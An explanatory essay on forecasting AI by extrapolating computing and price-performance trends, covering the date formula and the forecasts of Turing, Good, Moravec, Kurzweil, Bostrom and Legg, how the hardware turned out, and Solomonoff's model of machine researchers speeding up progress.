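# Forecasting AI by extrapolating computing trends: the method, the time-scale objection and the track record

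## How a computing trend is turned into a date for AI

Forecasting AI by extrapolating computing trends means extending the record of how fast computers have improved and finding the year when machines will have as much computing power as some ability seems to require. Alan Turing made a forecast of this general kind in 1950. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later developed the method using estimates of the brain's computing power, and since about 2018 researchers have applied it to the computing used to train AI models. These forecasts have the same parts, though their dates differ by decades.

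Forecasters combine a measured trend, such as the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys, with a threshold, the amount of computing at which they assume a given capability will exist. The threshold usually comes from an estimate of what the human brain does, which is much weaker evidence than the data behind the trend. Forecasters also assume that the capability will arrive when the trend reaches the threshold, or soon after, but they have had few ways to test this.

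Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it to predict later ones. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Forecasting AI Progress* as probably the most widely used statistical forecasting technique, and their main example of its success in AI is chess. In the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onward, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess suited the method because ratings measure what Russell and Norvig wanted to predict, and Kasparov's own rating gave them the threshold. A forecaster who starts from computing speed has neither a direct measure of AI capability nor a threshold to look up.

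### What the trends measure

A computer's speed is the number of operations, or elementary steps of arithmetic and logic, that it performs per second. Older forecasts often measure speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. AI researchers mostly count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are operations such as addition and multiplication on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP is an amount of computation and FLOP per second is a speed, but the two are often confused. A chip that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a million seconds, about twelve days, performs 10²¹ FLOP. Comparisons with the brain usually use the speed, while forecasts from training compute, the total arithmetic needed to make one AI model, use the amount.

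Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip. In the 1960s Gordon Moore, then at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, tracked several quantities, including cost per transistor, number of pins and logic speed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount that after some years it became clear that transistors per chip fitted a neat curve. In 1965 Moore said the number was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. The semiconductor industry later wrote the curve into its official roadmap. Some of the curve's regularity may therefore come from companies planning to keep to it, which is a reason to be cautious about treating it as a fact of nature.

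The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, pointed out that people who cite Moore's law may mean transistor density or processor speed, and may assume a doubling time of one year, two years or whatever the latest data show. He used 12 and 18 months for speed. To resolve the ambiguity, he restated the law as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar and kept the old name. Most AI forecasts need this quantity, called price-performance, because a budget limits how much computing anyone can use. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, also preferred it, arguing that it captures improvements in computer design that a transistor count misses.

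Measuring price-performance requires some choices. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) covers graphics processing units, the chips that do much of the computing in AI. It adjusts prices to 2024 dollars and counts only operations on 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven decimal places, so that old and new chips are comparable. Newer chips often run faster on less precise numbers, so a series like this omits that gain.

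The doubling time also depends on which chips are counted. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for the graphics chips machine-learning researchers typically used and every 2.95 years for the top chips of each period. A newer Epoch AI estimate weights AI chips by what buyers spent on them from 2023 to 2025 and gives a doubling time of 1.7 years, with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 2.3. In that estimate, performance per dollar rose only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A curve fitted in mid-2024 would have given a doubling time of about twelve years.

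Forecasters usually draw such data on a logarithmic chart, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by ten. Steady exponential growth appears there as a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time, and the trend can be extended with a ruler. When Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, however, the line curved upward. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether the forecaster extends the latest slope, the average slope or the curvature.

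### The date formula

Suppose that computing now stands at level C and doubles every D years. After t years it will stand at C × 2^(t/D). Setting this equal to the threshold and solving for t gives

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present level)

The logarithm to base 2 counts doublings. Log₂ of 8 is 3, because three doublings turn 1 into 8. Closing a millionfold gap between the present level and the threshold takes about 20 doublings, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. That would take 30 years with a doubling time of 18 months, or 10 years with a doubling time of six months.

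Both doubling times have real counterparts. People have long said that processor speed doubles every eighteen months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that the training compute of leading AI models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Fourfold growth a year is one doubling every six months. Training compute can grow faster than price-performance because developers buy more chips as well as better ones.

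If the threshold was too low by a factor of a thousand, reaching the correct one takes about ten more doublings. That moves the date 15 years later on the 18-month trend and 5 years later on the six-month trend.

| Doubling time | Wait for a millionfold gap | Added if the threshold is 10 times higher | Added if it is 1,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 40 years | 6.6 years | 20 years |
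| 18 months | 30 years | 5.0 years | 15 years |
| 12 months | 20 years | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 6 months | 10 years | 1.7 years | 5 years |

Bostrom's paper applies the formula with the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, as the present level. He used two estimates for the brain: about 10¹⁷ operations per second, from counting neurons, synapses and signals, and 10¹⁴, which Moravec had reached by scaling up from the retina. With the lower estimate, brain-equivalent hardware would arrive between 2004 and 2008, depending on whether speed doubled every 12 or every 18 months. With the higher one, it would arrive in about 2015 or 2024. (The bare formula gives 2014 and 2022, slightly earlier than his printed dates.) These dates were for the best supercomputers, and Bostrom allowed up to another decade before AI researchers had such machines to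 experiment with. The forecast therefore also depends on whose computer is used as the present level.

### Errors in the threshold and errors in the growth rate

The formula multiplies the doubling time by a logarithm containing the threshold. Getting the threshold wrong by a given factor therefore adds or subtracts a fixed number of doublings, which take less time when the trend is faster. Forecasters have long relied on this. Bostrom noted that raising his brain estimate tenfold would add only three to five years, and Kurzweil that a factor of 100 made a difference of about six years. The evaluation group METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, which is the length of task a system completes at a stated success rate, with length measured in skilled-human working time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time horizon doubles around every seven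 months, and concludes that a tenfold error in the measurements would move the arrival date by only about two years, close to the 23 months the formula gives.

An error in the doubling time has a larger effect, because it multiplies the whole wait. If doublings take 50% longer than the forecaster thought, the wait is 50% longer too. The 90% interval for the doubling time in Epoch AI's recent chip trend is 1.4 to 2.3 years. Across a millionfold gap, that gives a wait of 28 years at the fast end and 46 at the slow end. At the central doubling time of 1.7 years, a forecaster would have to get the threshold wrong by a factor of about 1,500 to move the date by the same 18 years. METR's forecast shows a smaller effect of the same kind. When METR fitted only the results from 2024 and 2025 instead of the full six years, the date at which AI could complete month-long tasks half the time came about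 2.5 years sooner, a bigger shift than the tenfold measurement error produced.

The choice of threshold still matters. Raising it tenfold delays the forecast date relatively little, but estimates of the brain's computing power differ by many factors of ten, and Sarma and colleagues observe that in models of this family modest changes to the biological assumptions can move the answer by decades. The delay per factor of ten also stays small only if the trend lasts through the extra years. This is a problem for Bostrom's example. He thought that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond about 2012, but both of his dates for the higher threshold, 2015 and 2024, are later than that.

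### Where such a forecast can fail

A forecast built this way can fail because the trend bends, because the threshold is wrong, or because computing was not what AI lacked.

Computing trends can slow down or speed up. Bostrom listed physical limits on how densely matter can process information, and added that chip progress would slow if research funding levelled off. Kurzweil agreed that progress in each chip technology eventually levels off, but held that a new technology then takes over, so that computing as a whole keeps accelerating. He counted four such transitions so far. His argument relies on a past pattern continuing, and a past pattern is a weak safeguard when nobody understands what produces it. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates the danger with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Its neutron count doubled every two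 minutes, a manageable pace that depended on a small fraction of neutrons emerging late. If the neutrons released immediately had produced the same slight surplus on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Enrico Fermi knew this from the physics and could not have learned it from a graph of neutron counts.

Explaining the computing trend means considering the people who do the research and how fast they think. Calendar time is time in the outside world, while subjective time measures how much thinking a mind gets done. A mind running twice as fast as before has two subjective years in each calendar year. Kurzweil imagines scientists who think a thousand times faster than today's, for whom one calendar year would be like a millennium. The difference between calendar and subjective time matters only when some things speed up and others do not. As Sandberg (2018) remarks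 in a paper on computing speed and human values, nothing would change if everything sped up equally.

The time-scale objection to trend extrapolation is that researchers thinking at human speed produced every computing trend on record, so those trends show only how much progress humans make in a calendar year. Once much faster minds do the research, a doubling that used to take two calendar years might take two years as those minds experience time, which could be much less calendar time.

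Even a trend that holds perfectly gives the wrong date if the threshold is wrong. Bostrom's two brain estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, and neither is based on having built a machine that thinks. Sarma and colleagues object more generally that the step from brain-equivalent computing (the operations per second needed to match a brain) to general intelligence is "assumed rather than demonstrated". Some thresholds do not refer to a single brain. According to the reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil's date of 2045 for a technological singularity appears to combine a hardware trend with a guess about how much machine computation it would take to disrupt human society.

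Enough computing also does not guarantee the capability, as forecasters who used the method acknowledged. Kurzweil called the hardware "necessary but not sufficient", and Bostrom devoted much of his paper to where the software might come from. If the capability depends on a technique nobody has found yet, the hardware date is at best the earliest year in which that technique could run.

Other evidence from chess is less encouraging. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) plots the Elo ratings of chess programs from the 1980s onward. On the Elo scale, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time. The ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, while the computing capacity behind them grew exponentially and the algorithms improved at a similar rate. Russell and Norvig correctly predicted the 1997 date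 by extending the ratings themselves. To predict it from computing power, they would have needed to know how many rating points each doubling added, and no such conversion was available for general intelligence.

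## Forecasts from the speed and price of computers, 1950 to 2011

### Turing's fifty years

Alan Turing based his forecast on a test because he had no measure of intelligence to extrapolate. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) described an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and has to say which is which. The players are at first a man and a woman, and then a machine takes the man's place. Turing believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes.

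Turing's threshold was a storage capacity of 10⁹ binary digits, or about 125 megabytes. Estimates of the brain's storage at the time ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ digits. Turing favoured the low end, and guessed that people use most of this storage to keep visual impressions and very little for the higher kinds of thinking. The Manchester computer held about 165,000 digits, some 6,000 times less than his threshold, so storage had to double about once every four years to reach it by 2000. He thought engineering was unlikely to fall short, but he fitted no curve to support this. He also thought computers were probably fast enough already, because their parts comparable to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

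Turing considered writing the program the main problem. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and reckoned that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might finish the job if they discarded nothing. (That comes to about 10⁹ digits.) He wanted a quicker method, and proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it.

The storage Turing forecast arrived early. Supercomputers had a billion bytes of memory by 1990, eight times his figure, according to *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998). The program he forecast took until about 2025. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), people held five-minute conversations with a human and an AI system at the same time, then said which was the human. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, 73%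 of the time. They were therefore right only 27% of the time, far below the 70% Turing had allowed. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, given the same instructions, 56% of the time. The figure was 21% for GPT-4o, a baseline, and 23% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

Two earlier experiments had come close, though they are harder to compare with Turing's forecast because each interrogator spoke to one partner instead of choosing between two. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) reported that the best version of GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. Jones and Bergen (2024) reported figures of 54% and 67% in a follow-up, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*.

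Turing was therefore about 25 years too early. His storage threshold also looks low. At 16 bits each, the 405 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) of the LLaMa model take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, 6,500 times his threshold, although a much smaller program might also pass. It is less clear how much passing the test reveals about intelligence. Participants in the 2023 experiment distinguished humans from machines mainly by linguistic style and by social and emotional traits, and Jones and Bergen concluded that intelligence in the narrow sense is not enough to pass. ELIZA, a program with almost no intelligence in that sense, came within seven percentage points of Turing's mark in 2025.

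### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, expected much more, and sooner. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would then produce a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, and spending a small percentage more would produce one with that of the baby Newton. People could educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. His guess for all this, "for what it is worth", was 1978.

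Good's hardware argument was about cost. The cerebral cortex has about 10¹⁰ neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites (the branches that receive signals), which suggested that the machine would be very expensive. But he allowed that he might have overestimated the cost, because electronic components would eventually work about a million times faster than neurons. The argument includes no rate of growth, so neither 1978 nor any other year follows from it.

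A few years later, Good (1966) allowed more time in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (an essay often dated 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, and since designing machines is one of those activities, he expected it to set off an "intelligence explosion". Good judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge later quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity*.

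Two of Good's side remarks have proved more accurate than his dates. He expected that a machine doing one operation at a time would fall short even with a millionfold advantage in speed, and that it would have to be "ultraparallel", according to an excerpt on organism.earth. In 1962 he had also suggested that if machine intelligence reached a ceiling, machines might still translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of the work would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted humans.

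### Moravec's retina calculation

Hans Moravec's forecast was the first of these to use the full method, because it had both a threshold and a measured trend. To estimate the threshold, he took a piece of nervous tissue whose function engineers already knew how to program, measured how much computing the program needed, and scaled up to the whole brain.

The retina suited him because biologists understand it well and because robot vision programs do something similar. A million nerve fibres lead from the retina to the brain. Each one reports on its own patch of the image, signalling an edge or a movement, and the retina as a whole handles about ten such images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. In millions of instructions per second (MIPS), that gives

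1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1,000 MIPS

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second

The threshold depends heavily on how Moravec scaled from the retina to the brain. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which makes the brain at least 30,000 times larger, so his factor of 100,000 is a round number. Scaling by neurons changes the threshold more. He put the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, which lowers the threshold to a million MIPS.

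Anders Sandberg raised this in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), which the journal published with the article. He considered neuron counts a better guide than volume, and concluded that Moravec's threshold might be ten or a hundred times too low. (He had the direction wrong, since fewer neurons per unit volume in the brain than in the retina would make the threshold too high.) His own estimate, based on the columns of cells in the cortex and the signals passing between them, was 10¹⁰ MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec answered that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, so it should get the most computation out of each unit of volume. He conceded that the retina might be unusual. His estimate would be too high if evolution had packed the retina more densely than other tissue because vision matters so much, or too low if the need to be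 transparent had limited it.

Working from function does have one clear advantage, which is that it would let Moravec answer an objection from another commentator, Paul Hughes. Hughes argued that neurons contain elaborate internal structures that could themselves be computing, but Moravec's method measures what a patch of retina achieves, whatever goes on inside its cells.

He offered two checks on the result. The first used IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine one position, so at chess Deep Blue was equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. This is weak support, because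 nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible. The second check compared memory with speed. At one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, and computers have usually had about one megabyte per MIPS. That ratio gives 100 million MIPS, which matches his figure for the brain but depends on the guess of one byte per synapse.

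### How Moravec's threshold and dates moved

Moravec was unusually frank about how he revised his forecasts. In 1974 he estimated that the brain performs 10¹² switching operations per second. The cost of a transistor had been falling a hundredfold every decade, from $100 in 1950 to a cent in 1970. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled thinking that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that speed in about ten years by linking a million microprocessors, for a few billion dollars. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he still held that engineers could close a millionfold gap in ten years and that human equivalence might come in the next decade. When no such project appeared, he changed both his calculation and his assumption about who would buy the computer.

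| When | How he estimated the brain | Operations per second | Machine and date expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching operations | 10¹² | Linked microprocessors, after ten years of Apollo-scale effort |
| End of the 1970s | The same | 10¹² | A supercomputer in about 20 years, with effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
| 1988 | Retina, scaled by neuron count | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
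| 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

Between the last two rows, the threshold rose tenfold and the price fell tenfold, so each dollar had to buy a hundred times more computing. That required six or seven more doublings, but the forecast date hardly changed because the trend had sped up. In Moravec's chart of 150 machines built since 1900, computing per dollar doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s.

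His date can be reconstructed with the formula given earlier. He put the computers running AI programs in 1998 at about 500 MIPS, which leaves a 200,000-fold gap, or between 17 and 18 doublings. Doubling every 12 months closes the gap by about 2016, every 18 months by about 2024, and every two years by about 2033. His "before 2030" therefore did not require the 12-month rate to last.

The 2004 account does not quite match the 1988 book, *Mind Children*. Hal Finney (1999), in a mailing list post, quoted the book's prediction that $10 million supercomputers would have human-level computing power before 2010, and that $1,000 personal computers would have it by 2030. Finney noted that Moravec now predicted human levels of intelligence by 2040, so the date had slipped by ten to thirty years in about ten years. The comparison is a little unfair, since the 1988 dates were for hardware and the 2040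 date was for intelligence, but it does show that Moravec had come to expect a gap between the two. Moravec (1999), in *Robot*, expected machines to reach human level by 2040, at least a decade after he expected cheap hardware to be ready, and to surpass it by 2050. Moravec (2003) said only that robots should reach human-scale intelligence before 2050.

### McCarthy's objection and Hanson's question

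Moravec recalled that John McCarthy, his adviser at Stanford and one of the founders of AI, argued in many essays that existing computers were powerful enough and that AI lacked theory, to the extent of "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), his reply to Moravec's *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), McCarthy doubted that current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the present processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought that present computers could reach human level if people programmed them well enough.

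One can believe that AI needs new ideas without believing that a one-MIPS computer could run them, and the first claim is easier to defend.

Moravec thought that attitudes like McCarthy's had held the field back. He estimated that general computing power grew a hundred thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, while the computers available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS, roughly the level of an insect. This was because budgets shrank as fast as computers improved. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) describes researchers moving from $10 million supercomputers in the 1960s to $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations after that. Once prices could fall no further, the power available to AI programs began to rise, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998, and programs started reading text, recognising speech and driving vehicles across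 country. Moravec took this as evidence that AI had stalled for lack of computing power and would now advance as that power grew.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whose computer sets the pace of AI progress in Moravec's argument. If it is the median researcher's, he wrote, then one could greatly speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. If it is the largest computer available to any AI researcher, then Moravec had to show how large that was between 1960 and 1990, and Hanson believed some groups had used powerful parallel machines. Hanson also worried that the evidence came from chess, vision and speech, where progress had followed computer speed, and which many researchers avoided because speed limited those fields. Those researchers had chosen problems that they thought were limited by a lack of knowledge,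 and he saw no particular reason for progress on those problems to track hardware.

Moravec replied that in 1992 he had tried half a dozen ways of running his robot program on a big machine, a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. Communication delays kept it to about 40 MIPS, and his desktop workstation already gave him 20. As for firing people, he agreed that giving the equipment of 99% of AI laboratories to the remaining 1% would multiply those laboratories' computing power by a hundred, which was worth about seven years of progress, but he expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that by Moravec's logic the trade would still be worth making.

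Moravec then described a simple model with 1,000 researchers, each with a 100-MIPS computer costing $100,000 a year, in which the price of computing halves every year. Full AI needs 100 million MIPS, so it arrives in about year 20. If half the researchers leave and the rest take over their computers, each has twice the power and the hardware is ready in year 19. With 125 researchers left it is ready in year 17, and with ten in year 14. He did not count the saved salaries. Many advances depend on luck, he wrote, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". The remaining researchers would have to make all the discoveries that the original thousand would have made, and he did not believe ten people could.

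This changes the original claim considerably, because progress now depends on the number of trials as well as the power of each computer, and a forecaster needs to know how one trades off against the other. Hanson asked for an economic production function relating computers and researchers to successful trials. Without one, he noted, the model could imply an absurd plan. If adding researchers never brought diminishing returns, it would be best to stop research at once and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap. Moravec never supplied the function, and relied instead on the judgement that computer power was the pacing factor under current circumstances.

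Moravec also misjudged who would pay. He saw no reason to dedicate a $20 million supercomputer to imitating one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans" were available. When another commentator, David Villa, suggested spending the money anyway, Moravec replied that it would take hundreds of millions of dollars and that too few people saw the need. Companies later spent far more than that on computers for AI, so the largest machines became the relevant ones.

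### Kurzweil, Bostrom and Legg

Ray Kurzweil used a higher threshold and a faster trend than Moravec. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it by about 2019. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. A short calculation by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes advanced technology, gives a similar date. The institute puts the brain at about 10¹⁶ operations per second and a top-end PC at a hundred-thousandth of that. If computing per dollar improves about 300-fold every decade, cheap machines would match the brain in the late 2020s.

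Kurzweil's later date, 2045 for the singularity, assumes much more computing power. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. If a trillion dollars a year goes into computers, each year's production then roughly equals the capacity of all living human brains, which he put at 10²⁶ calculations per second. Kurzweil did not consider this disruptive enough, so he placed the singularity in the mid-2040s, when $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and a year's production would be a billion times all human intelligence. AI Impacts found it unclear why the multiple should be a billion, and why equalling the whole human race would not already be disruptive.

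Kurzweil's date for the singularity requires growth in computing per dollar to keep accelerating, though his date for human-level AI could hold under ordinary exponential growth. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes 30 doublings, and his figures fit them into about 13 years, or one every five months. If computing per dollar doubled once a year instead, the increase would take until the 2060s.

He repeated both forecasts, for 2029 and 2045, in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). The Turing test he has in mind for 2029 is stricter than the one GPT-4.5 passed, since the rules of a bet he made on it call for two-hour interviews.

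Bostrom's 1998 paper argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the new century. He calculated his upper threshold by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he gave as 10¹⁷. For software he relied on neuroscience, and made a "wild guess" that within about fifteen years, by 2012, researchers would know enough about how the brain is wired and learns to copy the basic principles.

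Unlike the other forecasters, Bostrom kept adding postscripts. In 2005 he reported that hardware had passed the lower threshold and that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. He also noted that Blue Brain, a project to simulate brain tissue in fine detail, implied about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second for a whole brain, a hundred times his upper figure. In 2008 he explained that arguing for a date did not mean believing it, and he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. By then the hardware half of his argument had come true, and he had become less confident of the conclusion, or at least more explicit about his doubts.

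At the end of 2011, a year after he co-founded the AI company DeepMind, Shane Legg wrote on his blog that he was leaving his prediction for human-level AI unchanged. He gave it as a probability distribution, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the mean. The mean is later because the distribution had a long tail of late dates. He had expected computing power and data to keep growing exponentially, which would give people a strong reason to find algorithms that could use both. He didn't say that computers had to match the brain's computing power by a particular date, so his forecast is hard to check against hardware alone.

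### What the hardware did

The forecasts for supercomputers were accurate. Moravec noted that Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers in 2004 for about $6 million and measured more than 10¹³ operations per second. By the threshold he used in 1988, this met his forecast from that year that a $10 million machine would have human-level power before 2010. According to Bostrom, IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second by October 2005, so supercomputers passed 10¹⁴ within his forecast window of 2004 to 2008. The speed of the fastest machine had doubled about every 13 months since December 1997, the starting point of his forecast.

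Growth then slowed, with a doubling time of about 17 months from Blue Gene/L to the American supercomputer Summit. Summit passed 10¹⁷ on the standard benchmark in 2018, reaching about 1.2 × 10¹⁷. That was still between Bostrom's two dates for the higher threshold, 2015 and 2024.

Around 2004 the clock speed of ordinary processors levelled off at 3 to 4 gigahertz, mainly because faster chips produced too much heat. Since then most of the gains have come from doing more operations in parallel. Bostrom anticipated this in a 2000 postscript, which noted that Blue Gene would get its power from massive parallelism and warned that processor speed and computing per dollar might diverge. He had also argued that once human-level AI existed, hardware twice as fast would make it think twice as fast. When the extra power comes from more processors, that is true only of thinking that can be split among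 them.

Cheap machines reached Moravec's threshold roughly when he predicted. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for games, went on sale in January 2025 with a list price of $1,999 and a peak speed of about 10¹⁴ floating-point operations per second on 32-bit numbers. That price is about $1,000 in 1998 money, though it covers only the card and not the rest of the computer. Kurzweil's 1999 forecast was less accurate. He predicted 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second for the same money by 2019, but six years later the card reached only 1/200 of that speed. Even the card's advertised speed for very coarse 4-bit arithmetic, about 3.4 × 10¹⁵, is only about a sixth of what he predicted.

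These comparisons treat one floating-point operation as equal to one of Moravec's instructions, which is often wrong. An instruction may add two numbers, fetch something from memory or determine which instruction runs next. Moravec derived his MIPS figures from benchmark programs that tested a computer's memory as well as its arithmetic, and he found that different benchmarks usually agreed to within a factor of two. Sandberg thought this approach worked well enough for similar programs on similar machines but doubted that it meant much between very different ones.

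The graphics card approaches its peak rating only when it can run thousands of identical calculations at once. Moravec's trouble with the Connection Machine shows how far a parallel computer can fall below its rating on a program that does not divide neatly into parallel parts. Deep Blue, a more extreme case, was equivalent to a computer of 3 million MIPS at chess, but by Moravec's estimate to one of only about 1,000 MIPS at anything else.

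The two units are reasonably close for the retina, because finding edges means repeating the same arithmetic across an image. They are also close for artificial neural networks, which consist mostly of multiplications and additions. The units are far apart for a program that reasons through a long chain of steps, each depending on the one before. Most AI researchers were writing this kind of program when Moravec made his first estimates.

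Specialised chips turned out to matter more than Moravec expected. Dan Clemmensen, an engineer who commented on the 1998 article, thought that $6,000 worth of reprogrammable chips could match Deep Blue and be turned to other tasks, in which case the hardware for human-level AI already existed. Moravec accepted that special hardware sometimes helps, and mentioned graphics chips, but he thought the advantage might not last because general-purpose processors kept catching up. In AI, general-purpose processors did not catch up, and graphics chips became standard.

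### Where the hardware dates left intelligence

Supercomputers passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power in 2005 without any visible effect on AI. That alone does not refute him, since he had said researchers would have to wait for the power to become cheap and expected intelligence well after the hardware. But it does count against treating the date when hardware matches the brain as the date when machine intelligence arrives. The Polish computer scientist Włodzisław Duch gave another reason for doubt in his comment on the 1998 article, recalling that Japan's Fifth Generation project had promised a certain number of logical inferences per second "and not much came out of it".

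McCarthy was right that AI needed ideas it did not have in 1976. Nothing has supported his belief that the computers of that time would have been enough, and the systems that now hold humanlike conversations use vastly more computing. Their success also blurs Hanson's distinction between problems short of computing and problems short of knowledge. Language models acquire much of their knowledge by processing enormous amounts of text, so for them a shortage of knowledge was largely a shortage of computing and data. Neither side in 1998 quite described this, though Moravec came close when he predicted that learning would matter more as computers grew more powerful.

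LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that passed for human in 2025, allows a rough comparison with Moravec's threshold. A language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, that it produces. At ten tokens a second, a brisk conversational pace, LLaMa-3.1-405B therefore needs about 8 × 10¹² operations per second, less than a tenth of Moravec's figure for the brain. This suggests that his threshold was the right order of magnitude, or even too high, for running a program that could pass Turing's test. It doesn't prove the threshold correct, because holding a conversation is only part of what people do.

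Training such a program takes far more computation than running it. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train this model, which would take a computer running at Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second about 12,000 years. Moravec expected big computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times more powerful than those inside the robots, to learn from large training sets, and every robot to get a copy of the result. Even a factory computer would have needed about 12 years to train LLaMa. Moravec based his dates on the price of the computer inside the robot and left out the computation needed for training.

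## The objection that machine researchers would not keep human time, 1985 to 2013

Kurzweil's forecasts continue the same trend past the year when he expects machines to match people. After that, machines could do the research that improves computers, and it is unclear why they would keep to the doubling time that human researchers set. Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field, had already published a model in which machine researchers do not keep to that doubling time.

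### Solomonoff's growing community

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, listed milestones for AI. He thought that the main bottleneck, a general theory of problem solving, could take 1 to 50 years, and that machines with roughly human ability in fields such as mathematics and computer science might follow a decade or so later. He did not use a trend to date these early milestones, but he thought the price of computing would determine how fast AI progressed after them.

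In his model, a dollar buys twice as much computing every four years as long as the community of computer scientists stays the same size. Machines that can do computer science enlarge the community. Once they match the human scientists in capacity, the community is twice as big and the doubling takes two years. Cheaper computing then pays for more machine scientists, who shorten the doubling time again. Solomonoff wrote this as two equations:

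dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the community, with the human one counted as 1, x is computing power per dollar, and R is the rate of spending on machine scientists. A is 0.173, which makes x double every four years when c is 1. Together the equations give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because c is squared, a large community that doubles in size grows about four times as fast. For any positive R, c becomes infinite at a definite date (a finite-time singularity). If one year's spending would buy machines equal to the whole human community at the starting price (R = 1), the singularity comes after 4.6 years. It comes after about 11 years with a tenth of that spending, and after about 21.5 years with a hundredth.

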